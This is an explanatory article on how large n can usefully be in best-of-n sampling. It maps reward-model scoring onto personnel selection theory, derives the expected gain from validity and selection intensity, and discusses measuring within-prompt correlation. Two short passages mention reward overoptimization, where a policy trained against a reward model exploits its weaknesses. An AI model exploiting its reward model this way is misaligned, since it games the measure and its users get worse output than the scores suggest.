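# How selective can best-of-n sampling be when the reward model is an imperfect judge?

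## Best-of-n sampling as a hiring decision

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. The score is meant to predict the response's quality, but the prediction is imperfect. When n is 2 or 4, the chosen response is still fairly ordinary. With hundreds of responses, the highest score is extreme, and it may be due as much to the reward model's mistakes as to the response itself. Whoever uses the method therefore has to decide how large n should be.

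A firm with more applicants than openings tests everyone and hires the top scorers, knowing that the test predicts job performance only roughly. Since the 1930s, industrial psychologists have studied how many people a firm should test for each opening, and most of the quantities they defined apply to best-of-n sampling with little change.

### The procedure and its uses

Best-of-n sampling needs only responses from the model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to improve an in-car assistant bought from another company. The manufacturer cannot change the assistant's parameters, but it can request several replies and choose among them.

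How much best-of-n sampling helps depends on how much the responses differ in quality and how well the scorer can tell them apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four responses to a prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect scorer picks the first, but a scorer that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. If the four were equally good, even a perfect scorer would do no better than chance.

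The simplest use of best-of-n sampling is reranking, where a service generates several answers to a question and shows the best-scoring one. Developers of software agents do the same with whole attempts at a task. In All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, a coding agent solved 60.6% of a set of real software problems with one attempt each, and 66.4% when a critic model chose among five. Some of that gain came from ordinary software tests, which removed failing patches before the final choice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) isolates the scorer's contribution better by comparing several scorers on one fixed pool of attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the attempts chosen by a small purpose-built scorer succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by the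 much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Rejection sampling uses the same kind of selection to produce training data. Developers generate many responses, keep the good ones and train the model on them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard method for training agents. The filter is often an automatic check. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical-world agents, developers generated four reasoning traces per question and discarded any whose final answer failed such a check. Conversation has no equivalent check, so *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) used models of user preference to filter responses to real users' messages. Unlike a filter with a pass mark, which may keep all of the responses or none, best-of-n sampling always keeps exactly one, even when all of them are bad.

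### Where the score comes from

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or grade answers consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters until the numbers fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

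The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices. If the scores of two responses differ by d, the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). A difference of 0 gives an even chance, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave every predicted choice for that prompt unchanged, so the training data cannot fix the level of the scores. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, which is one reason it suits reward models well. Many developers skip the training and ask a general language model to grade each response, say from 0 to 100. Such an LLM judge does the same job as a trained scorer, and the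 term "reward model" covers both.

### The terms of the correspondence

| Hiring | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|
| An opening | A prompt |
| An applicant | A response |
| The applicant pool | The responses the model could give to that prompt |
| Test score | The reward model's score |
| Job performance, which psychologists call the criterion | True quality (V), such as correctness or careful human judgment |
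| Validity | The correlation ρ between score and true quality among responses to one prompt |
| Selection ratio: openings per applicant | 1/n |
| Base rate: the share of applicants who would do well if hired without the test | The share of the model's responses that are acceptable without selection |
| Cost of recruiting and testing | Cost of generating and scoring responses |

Validity is the correlation between score and true quality among the candidates under consideration. At 0 the test is useless, and at 1 it ranks candidates perfectly. For reward models, the most important part of this definition is the restriction to the candidates under consideration, because best-of-n sampling only compares responses to the same prompt. Easy prompts tend to draw better responses, so a reward model that merely recognises them can show a respectable correlation over a whole dataset and still be unable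 to tell which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Similarly, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, validity depends on both the score and the decision it is used for, and validity figures from earlier research are not constants.

The selection ratio is the share of candidates kept, which is 25% for n = 4 and 1% for n = 100. The base rate is the share of candidates that are good before any selection. If a model solves a given problem in 30% of its attempts, the base rate for that prompt is 0.3. Selection cannot help when the base rate is 0 or 1, because the candidates are then all bad or all good.

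### A short history of selection theory

In the 1920s psychologists judged a test by how much it reduced the error in predicting one person's performance. The results were discouraging, as Zeidner and Johnson (1989) recount in *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs*. On Clark Hull's index of forecasting efficiency, 1 − √(1 − ρ²), a test with validity ρ = 0.50 improves on chance by only 13%. A 1984 survey put the average validity of real tests at 0.28, which gives an improvement of 4%.

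But an employer only needs its hires to be better, on average, than people picked at random, which doesn't require an accurate forecast for each applicant. Hull himself noted in a 1928 footnote that a high cutoff score raises the average performance of those who pass. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell built on this in 1939 with tables of success rates. In their tables, if half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the firm hires the top-scoring tenth, a test with a validity of 0.20 raises the share of satisfactory hires from 50% to 64%.

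In 1946 Hubert Brogden found a much more favourable way to read the validity coefficient. At any fixed selection ratio, validity equals the fraction of a perfect test's gain that the real test delivers, so the same 0.28 gives 28% of the best possible gain. This result requires that expected performance rise in a straight line with the score, and that scores and performance have distributions of the same shape. The straight line may be a fair approximation for most of a reward model's score range, but the main worry about large n is that it may not hold at the very top.

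Brogden's 1949 paper expressed the gain in dollars and subtracted the cost of testing. In 1957, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser made the calculation part of a general theory of decisions. They distinguished a choice about one person from a policy that an institution applies repeatedly, where only the average result matters. Best-of-n sampling is a policy in this sense, so it can be worth using even though it will pick badly on many prompts.

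The theory was then little used for thirty years, which Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, attribute to the difficulty of putting a money value on the spread of job performance. Once psychologists had a method for that, some of their estimates became very large. John Hunter calculated that employers using the US Employment Service would have gained about $80 billion from optimal test use in 1980. The formula multiplies validity by the spread of performance and by a measure of selectivity, and an expert committee, in National Academies Press' *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, thought Hunter's figure for each was too high. He had used a validity of 0.5, while the committee thought 0.1 to 0.3 more likely. It estimated the total gain at $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Using an optimistic validity for a reward model could lead to the same kind of overestimate.

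AI researchers have begun to borrow from these results. Geneticists use the breeder's equation to predict how plants and animals respond to selection, and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies it to an AI judge that screens a batch of candidates.

### Where the correspondence is loose

As Cabrera and Raju note, a firm's needs usually fix the number of hires, so the firm can become more selective only by recruiting more applicants, which costs money. A user of best-of-n sampling can raise n from 10 to 500 by changing one setting. There is little evidence from hiring about selection this strict. The tables of Taylor and Russell, as reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, stop at a selection ratio of 0.05, which is best-of-20, while best-of-500 has a ratio of 0.002. Empirical evidence supports the straight-line relation between test scores and job performance,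 but it comes from employment tests and is a weak basis for conclusions about the top 0.2% of a reward model's scores.

Keeping the best response to each prompt also differs slightly from hiring the top fraction of applicants. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth of a very large pool averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten random draws averages 1.54. Using the hiring tables with a selection ratio of 1/n therefore slightly overstates the gain.

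Human applicants come from different schools and careers, whereas the n responses usually come from a single model and can be nearly identical. Landesberg's main benchmark mixes responses from models of two sizes and with different instructions. Landesberg separately tests repeated draws from one model, which is the more common case in practice. A validity measured on the mixed pool may not hold for responses from one model. In other ways, a single model is a more convenient source than a labour market, because its draws are independent and more are always available. The best applicants also sometimes turn down offers, which makes an employer's calculation inaccurate, but this problem doesn't arise with responses.

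Hiring also differs from best-of-n sampling in what happens to rejected candidates. The National Academies committee pointed out that testing could not improve the labour force as a whole, because the people one firm turns away go to work for another. Best-of-n sampling deletes rejected responses, so its gain in the quality of what users see is not offset by worse responses going to someone else.

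The largest difference appears when developers train the model on the responses that the reward model preferred. The next candidates then come from a model trained on the test's results, as if every applicant had studied the answer key, including its errors. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained against a reward model can drift from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The reward model's validity, if measured before training, may no longer hold afterwards. Ordinary best-of-n sampling avoids this particular problem because the model that writes the responses stays the same however large n becomes.

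### Three limits on n

The question of how large n can be has three separate answers, which are easy to confuse because each can appear as a curve that has stopped rising.

One limit is the cost limit, the n at which another sample no longer adds enough value to cover its cost. If scores are roughly normal, each doubling of n adds less quality than the one before, while the cost of generating and scoring samples doubles every time. Brogden saw the same effect in hiring, where a firm can do worse by being extremely selective than by being moderately selective when testing is very expensive. Quality may still be rising at the cost limit, but too slowly to justify more samples.

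Another is the quality peak, the n at which true quality is highest. Beyond it, stronger selection still raises the reward model's score but lowers true quality, which is called overoptimization. Schweisthal and colleagues show this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 test problems. For all three language models they plot, the average score of the selected response climbs with n while accuracy peaks and then declines. But Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found no statistically supported decline, also on GSM8K, using a different language model, four other reward models and 256 answers per problem. Some reward models may have no peak at all, in which case any n would be justified if samples were free.

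The evidence limit is the n beyond which the user's measurements cannot show whether quality is rising or falling. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of responses can guarantee continued improvement once n exceeds the size of the pool. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in the top 0.1% of its scores, where it favours some kind of nonsense. At n = 10, the winner comes from that region about 1% of the time, so a pilot study would be unlikely to reveal the problem. At n = 1,000, it comes from there 63% of the time. Estimates become unreliable even before n reaches the size of the pool, because large n favours responses that are rare in the recorded data, as Schweisthal and colleagues point out.

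The limits can fall in any order, and different things move them. Cheaper generation raises the cost limit but doesn't move the quality peak. A better reward model can push the peak outward or remove it, but the user can't tell whether it has without judging more responses per prompt. If a pilot study has 32 responses per prompt and quality is still rising at n = 32, the peak may be at n = 40 or n = 4,000, or there may be no peak.

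## Predicting the gain from n and validity

If scores and true quality are jointly normal within a prompt, the expected gain from best-of-n sampling is the product of three quantities:

gain = ρ × σ × e_n

The gain is the expected true quality of the chosen response minus that of a random one. The validity is ρ, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the model's responses to the prompt. The selection intensity e_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. "Jointly normal" means that scores and quality both follow bell curves, that average quality rises linearly with the score, and that quality varies equally around that average at every score.

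Suppose careful graders would give a model's answers to some question 60 points out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the reward model has a validity of 0.4. For n = 8, e_n is 1.42, so the gain is 0.4 × 10 × 1.42 = 5.7 points and the chosen answer should average 65.7. A perfect reward model would raise that average to 74.2.

### Deriving the formula

If score and quality are jointly normal, responses that score z standard deviations above the average for their prompt have an average quality of μ + ρσz, where μ is the average quality of all responses. With a validity of 0.4, responses that score two standard deviations above average have an average quality only 0.8 standard deviations above μ.

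The model draws the other n − 1 responses independently, so once a response's score is known, knowing that it beat the others adds no information about its quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore still μ + ρσz, where z is now the highest of n standard normal values.

The highest of the n standardized scores averages e_n, so the winner's quality averages μ + ρσe_n, which is ρσe_n more than the average for a random response. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* contains this proof and a simulation that agrees with it, though the simulation only checks the algebra and can't show that real scores are normal.

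The assumption that quality rises linearly with the score matters more than the assumption of normal distributions. If the relationship is linear but the scores have some other distribution, the first two steps still hold, and only e_n has to be replaced with a different number. If the relationship bends at high scores, the first step fails.

### The same formula in hiring and breeding

The hiring formula has the same form, with the average test score of the people hired in place of e_n. personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to a software package for hiring calculations, gives the example of a firm that hires the top fifth of applicants using a test with validity 0.35. The hires' test scores average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so their performance averages 0.49 standard deviations above mean performance. The breeder's equation has the same three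 factors, which breeders call intensity, accuracy and spread.

Brogden's reading of validity as a share of the perfect gain also follows. A perfect scorer (ρ = 1) gains σe_n and a real one gains ρσe_n, so the ratio is ρ at every n. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, repeated the condition that scores and performance have distributions of similar shape. LLM judges can violate this condition badly. Landesberg measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 for a judge that captured 21% of the perfect gain at n = 4, less than the 27% the formula predicts. That judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs, so chance often decided the winner.

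Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*, note that the breeder's equation strictly applies only to a single population in which the correlation is the same for all candidates. In best-of-n sampling, each prompt is its own population, with its own ρ and σ. The average gain over many prompts is e_n times the average of the products ρσ, which can differ greatly from the average ρ times the average σ. Suppose a reward model has a validity of 0.6 on a prompt where quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and 0.1 on a prompt where the standard deviation is 25 points. The products are 3 and 2.5, which average 2.75. Multiplying the average validity of 0.35 by the average standard deviation of 15 gives 5.25, almost twice as much.

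### How large e_n is

There is no simple formula for e_n in general, but a computer can find it by numerical integration. If Φ(z) is the probability that one standard normal draw is below z, then the probability that all n draws are below z, and so that the highest is, is Φ(z)ⁿ. Integrating over this distribution gives the average of the highest draw, which is e_n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results up to n = 200 and compares several approximations. A convenient one, due to Blom, is the point on the standard normal distribution below which a fraction (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25) of values lie. It gives 1.55 for n = 10 and 3.23 for n = 1,000, compared with exact values of 1.54 and 3.24.

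The last four columns of this table give the expected gain in units of σ.

| n | e_n | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
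| 128 | 2.59 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.59 |

A gain of 0.57σ, from n = 8 and ρ = 0.4, makes the average winner as good as a response at the 72nd percentile of the model's ordinary output. With the same reward model and n = 1,000, the average winner reaches about the 90th percentile.

These are averages, and individual winners vary widely. With ρ = 0.4 and n = 64, the chosen response is still worse than the model's average response about 16% of the time. It is also unlikely to be the best of the batch. In simulations with a correlation of 0.25, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds that the top scorer is truly the best candidate 58% of the time for n = 2, 18% for n = 10 and 11% for n = 20. A 50% chance of picking the best of 100 would require a correlation of about 0.91. Although the best response becomes harder to pick as n grows, the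 winner's expected quality still rises, and that is usually what a user of best-of-n sampling cares about.

### Why best-of-10 is weaker than hiring the top tenth

The hiring-table figure of 1.76 for the top tenth is the average score of everyone above a cutoff in an unlimited pool. The cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The average is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the share selected, or 0.1755/0.10.

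Best-of-10 sampling reaches only 1.54 because it must keep exactly one of the ten candidates for each prompt. A firm with 1,000 applicants and 100 openings can hire the 100 top scorers. Best-of-10 sampling on 100 prompts also keeps 100 out of 1,000, but about 35% of the prompts have no candidate above the 1.28 cutoff, and for those it has to keep a weaker one. Another 26% have two or more, and it discards all but one of them.

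| n | Average of the top 1/n, unlimited pool | Best of n (e_n) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 41% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.54 | 14% |
| 100 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.24 | 4% |

The unlimited-pool figure is least accurate at small n, where most people use best-of-n sampling. Plant breeders have the same problem when they select from small families. Okoye, Frisch and Herzog (2026) note in *Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses* that Burrows worked out a well-known correction when the exact values came only from printed tables. A few lines of code can now compute the exact values, so there is little reason to use the unlimited-pool figure for best-of-n.

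### Gains that shrink but never reverse

Under these assumptions, a larger n raises the expected quality of the winner whenever the reward model has positive validity. An extra response changes the winner only if it scores higher than the current one, and a higher score means higher expected quality. This argument requires only that expected quality keeps rising with the score, even among the highest scores. The relationship doesn't have to be linear, and the distributions don't have to be normal.

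Each additional response adds less than the one before, which Okoye and colleagues prove for independent draws from any continuous distribution with a finite mean. At ρ = 0.4, going from one response to two adds 0.23σ, while going from 64 to 128 adds 0.10σ, or one point if σ is 10 points.

The gain approaches a plateau, as they say, when quality has a maximum. A normal distribution has no maximum, so e_n grows without limit, roughly as √(2 ln n). This growth is so slow that it can look like a plateau. e_n is about 3.85 for n = 10,000 and only about 6.45 for n = ten billion.

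A user with a fixed total number of samples might want to draw more of them on prompts where ρσ is large, because each extra sample adds more there. Okoye and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for 20 barley crosses, giving each new plant to the cross where it would add the most, and proved that this allocation is optimal. Compared with equal family sizes, it raised the expected yield by only 0.06 to 0.11 decitons per hectare, on cross averages of about 83 to 97, even though the standard deviations of the crosses differed about fourfold. Using the same n for every prompt may therefore lose little, although prompts can differ more than barley crosses do. On some prompts, every response is equally good, so extra samples add nothing.

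Zero validity gives no gain at any n, and negative validity makes every increase in n harmful. The formula cannot produce a curve that rises and then falls, even when prompts differ in validity, because the average gain is always e_n times a constant. But Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured such a curve on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On at least some of those problems, expected correctness must have fallen as the score rose, so the straight-line assumption was wrong there.

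### From pairwise accuracy to validity

Developers often report how frequently a reward model picks the better of two responses, rather than the correlation between its scores and quality. If scores and quality are jointly normal, either number can be calculated from the other.

Take two random responses to the same prompt and subtract one from the other, in both quality and score. Subtraction doubles the variance of each and also doubles their covariance, so the correlation between the two differences is still ρ. The reward model is right when both differences have the same sign. By a formula that W. F. Sheppard published in 1899, both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), and both are negative with the same probability. The pairwise accuracy p is the sum:

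p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or equivalently ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2))

| Pairwise accuracy | Validity | Gain at n = 8, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.35 |

Near chance, each percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.03 to validity. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% nearly doubles the gain, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the gain by less than a fifth.

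The conversion is accurate only if the pairs are random draws from the responses the model would produce. Test sets often leave out pairs of nearly equal quality, which are the hardest to judge, and this makes the estimated validity too high. Errors in the reference labels make it too low. If a reward model is right on 75% of pairs but a random 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be 70%, and the conversion will give a validity of 0.59 instead of the true 0.71.

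Ties also complicate the conversion from agreement to validity. Landesberg's judge agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of pairs without ties, but on only 55.2% when each tie counted as half right. Those figures convert to validities of 0.53 and 0.16, neither of which is close to the measured within-prompt correlation of 0.27. When a scorer produces many ties, it is better to measure the correlation or the gain directly.

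### More candidates or a better judge

By this formula, a judge with half the validity needs an e_n twice as large to reach the same gain. Because e_n grows slowly with n, this can require far more candidates. A judge with validity 0.8 choosing among 4 responses gains 0.82σ, and a judge with validity 0.4 needs 32 responses to match it. If the better judge chooses among 8, the weaker one needs about 270.

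*Predict the Reward, Not the World* calls its version of this result a screening law. The paper is about AI agents that write machine-learning programs. Running one program can take hours, so a judge can save time by choosing which to run. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose language model, picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time. ForeCritic, a smaller judge trained on the results of real runs, did so 79.4% of the time. These accuracies convert to validities of 0.35 and 0.80, a ratio of 2.26. To match ForeCritic's gain from 8 candidates, where e_n is 1.42, DeepSeek-V3.2 needs an e_n of at least 3.21, which takes at least 907 candidates.

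The figure of 907 is very sensitive to the accuracies. GPT-5.1 was right on 58.8% of pairs, only 2.7 percentage points fewer than DeepSeek-V3.2, but by the same calculation it would need more than 30,000 candidates. ForeCritic's 79.4% accuracy includes many pairs with a program that it had seen in training. On pairs where both programs were new, it was right 71.5% of the time, which corresponds to a validity of 0.62. If DeepSeek's accuracy on those pairs were still 61.5%, it would need about 100 candidates, rather than 907, to match ForeCritic's 8.

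The paper calls the example illustrative and lists several limits:

- The two accuracies come from different test sets, and nobody fitted the curves to real agents.
- Normally distributed quality has no maximum, whereas a program's test score does.
- A judge that compares pairs might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no single score describes its preferences.
- The labels record which program won one run, and the winner of a noisy run isn't always the program with the higher expected score.
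- Whether it pays to screen more candidates also depends on what they cost to generate.

The last point can reverse the practical conclusion. If candidates are nearly free and a better judge would be expensive to train, generating 100 candidates may be cheaper than training the judge, though generating 30,000 rarely will be.

### The winner's curse

The winning response's expected score is e_n standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is only ρe_n standard deviations above average, so its score overstates its quality by (1 − ρ)e_n standard deviations on average. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

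In the example where answers average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, suppose the reward model's scores have the same average and spread, and its validity is 0.4. The winner of 8 answers has an average score of 74.2 and an average quality of 65.7. With 64 answers, these averages rise to 83.4 and 69.4, and with 1,000 they rise to 92.4 and 73.0. A developer who reported the winner's score as its quality would claim a 32-point improvement at n = 1,000 when the real improvement was 13 points.

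The overstatement grows from 8.5 points at n = 8 to 19.4 at n = 1,000, although the reward model is no worse at the larger n. At every n, 40% of the apparent improvement is real. Quality is still rising in this example, so a widening gap between score and quality is not evidence of overoptimization.

The remedy is to shrink the score toward the average before using it as a prediction. If a response scores z standard deviations above average, the prediction should be μ + ρσz. Breeders do this routinely with best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP). Melchinger and colleagues explain that such predictions have ρ times the standard deviation of the true values, and that a one-point difference between two predictions corresponds on average to a one-point difference in true value.

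With one model and one prompt, shrinking the scores keeps them in the same order, so the same response wins. Shrinking can change the winner when the candidates come from two sources and the reward model's validity differs between them. Suppose two language models produce answers of the same average quality and spread, and the reward model has a validity of 0.3 for the first model's answers and 0.6 for the second's. An answer from the first that scores 2.0 standard deviations above its model's average has a predicted quality of 0.6σ above average. An answer from the second that scores 1.5 standard deviations above its model's average has a predicted quality of 0.9σ above average, so it is the better choice despite its lower score. Melchinger and colleagues prove a corresponding result for breeding. With properly shrunken predictions, a single cutoff for all groups gives the largest gain,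 whereas with unshrunken estimates each group requires a different cutoff.

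## Measuring validity within a prompt

The validity in the gain formula is a within-prompt correlation, but developers commonly pool the responses to many prompts and correlate their scores with quality labels. The pooled correlation can be much higher than the within-prompt correlation, and is sometimes much lower.

### Two correlations in one

Split each score into the average score for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average, and split true quality in the same way. The pooled correlation is then a weighted sum of two correlations:

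r_pooled = √(B_S × B_V) × r_between + √(W_S × W_V) × r_within

The correlation r_between measures whether prompts with high average scores also have high average quality. r_within is computed from the deviations and is the validity ρ that best-of-n sampling depends on. B_S is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, W_S is the remaining share within prompts, and B_V and W_V are the corresponding shares for quality. The sum has no other terms because deviations average zero within every prompt and therefore cannot correlate with the prompt averages.

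All candidates for a prompt share its average, so r_between does not affect which one wins. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that r_between does matter to a developer who picks training examples from many prompts at once.

A large r_between can make a poor selector look good. The opposite error can also occur, because training on comparisons leaves the level of a reward model's scores arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose these arbitrary differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in scores, half the variance in quality lies between prompts, and the within-prompt validity is 0.6. The pooled correlation is 0.6 × √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.19, and a developer who looked only at that figure would reject a good reward model.

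r_within is the correlation between scores and quality labels after subtracting each prompt's mean score and mean label. A user who wants to predict the gain can estimate the average of ρσ directly by dividing each prompt's covariance of score and quality by the standard deviation of its scores, then averaging over prompts. A prompt on which every response gets the same score counts as zero. With four responses per prompt and normally distributed scores, the estimate is about 8% too low on average, because the standard deviation of four scores tends to be smaller than the true one.

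### A judge with a pooled correlation of 0.47

Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four responses, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one of them with different instructions) and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100. The reference labels were quality scores that came with the data, so they are themselves only a proxy for careful human judgment.

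GPT-5, the judge mentioned earlier that captured 21% of the perfect gain, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and a pooled correlation of 0.47. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. In the formula, these shares give r_between a weight of 0.77 and r_within a weight of 0.22. Within-prompt agreement therefore contributes about 0.06 to the pooled 0.47. A judge with the same r_between and no ability to rank responses to the same prompt would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, while one that ranked them perfectly would reach only 0.63.

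Landesberg defines a judge's recovery as the share of the gain from perfect selection that the judge achieves. GPT-5 had a recovery of 21% and picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

The gap between the two correlations depends on the data. On 512 mathematics problems, where only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts, the pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. Landesberg also found that developers can raise a pooled correlation without improving selection. Rescaling the scores of five judges with a curve that never reverses their order raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but changed recovery by −0.3 percentage points.

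Including bad responses in a test set causes a different distortion. The Chatbot Arena data included a fifth response to each prompt, which the model had been told to make unhelpful. Adding those responses raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, agreement on which of two responses was better from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery from 21% to 67%. The same judge was no better at telling the four ordinary responses apart. It ranked an ordinary response above an unhelpful one 98.2% of the time, and those easy comparisons raised every average. The correction for range restriction, the next step in setting n, describes how much a wider pool raises a correlation.

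### Does recovery equal validity?

Under the normal model, recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts, again choosing the best of four.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
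| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The prediction is fairly accurate here. Recovery is within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, while the pooled correlation overestimates recovery for all five. The remaining differences can still change the ranking of two judges with similar correlations. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, has a lower within-prompt correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but recovers more of the gain.

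The prediction was much less accurate in other tests. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%. On 300 pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the correlation was nearly the same, at 0.62, but recovery was 50%. GPT-4.1-nano, a small judge tested against GPT-5.2's labels, had a correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2%.

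The pilot that most closely matched ordinary use also had a poor result. For each of 24 prompts, Llama-3.3-70B wrote four responses under identical conditions and GPT-4.1-mini chose one. The pooled correlation with GPT-5.2's labels was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. Twenty-four prompts are too few to show that recovery is that low for repeated draws from one model, but the larger benchmark does not rule it out.

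Part of the discrepancy comes from the shape of the score distribution. If expected quality rises linearly with the score but the distributions aren't normal, recovery is ρ times the ratio of the average highest score among n responses to the average highest quality, each measured in standard deviations above the mean. For GPT-5 on the main benchmark, the ratio would have to be about 0.79.

A judge that gives most responses a 90 and a few bad ones a 60 would have a low ratio. Its correlation with quality comes from giving bad responses lower scores, and its scores can't distinguish among the rest. GPT-5's scores fit this description, since two or more responses tied for the highest score on 99% of prompts. The straight line is also a poor approximation on RewardBench 2, where most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones.

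Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful in practice at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. A fixed threshold is hard to defend, because a correlation of 0.2 may be enough if sampling takes very little compute and the responses differ widely in quality.

### Ties and pairwise judging

Ties were far more common in GPT-5's scores (67% of pairs) than in the reference labels (16%). The judge's scale of about 20 scores would have been enough if the judge had spread its scores over the scale within each prompt. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to 5 levels lowered it to 40.8%.

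One remedy for ties is to grade each response several times and average the grades, but this helps less than the number of ties would suggest. With five gradings per response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4% in a test on 500 prompts. Regrading just the two leading candidates, and only when their scores were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with fewer than half as many calls to the judge.

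Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked much better, at least at first. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery for best-of-2 rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The most informative pairs are the 3,662 that had tied under separate grading even though one response was better according to the reference labels. In side-by-side comparisons of these pairs, GPT-5 chose a response 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so it could evidently detect differences that its separate grades didn't reflect. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with an unhelpful response, which raised the overall figures.

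Extending this to four candidates gave conflicting results. Landesberg combined the available comparisons on 3,741 prompts into a ranking of four responses, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. Almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons, however. When the judge made all six on a smaller set of prompts, selection became worse:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate grades | Recovery, all six comparisons | Tokens used, relative to separate grades |
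|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times |

These samples are small, and GPT-5 scores 79.8% with separate grades but 21% on the main benchmark, so the two sets of prompts can hardly be comparable. Still, the results show that a judge that does well on pairs may not do well on four candidates. Comparing every pair also takes too much computation for larger n, because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 2,016 for n = 64.

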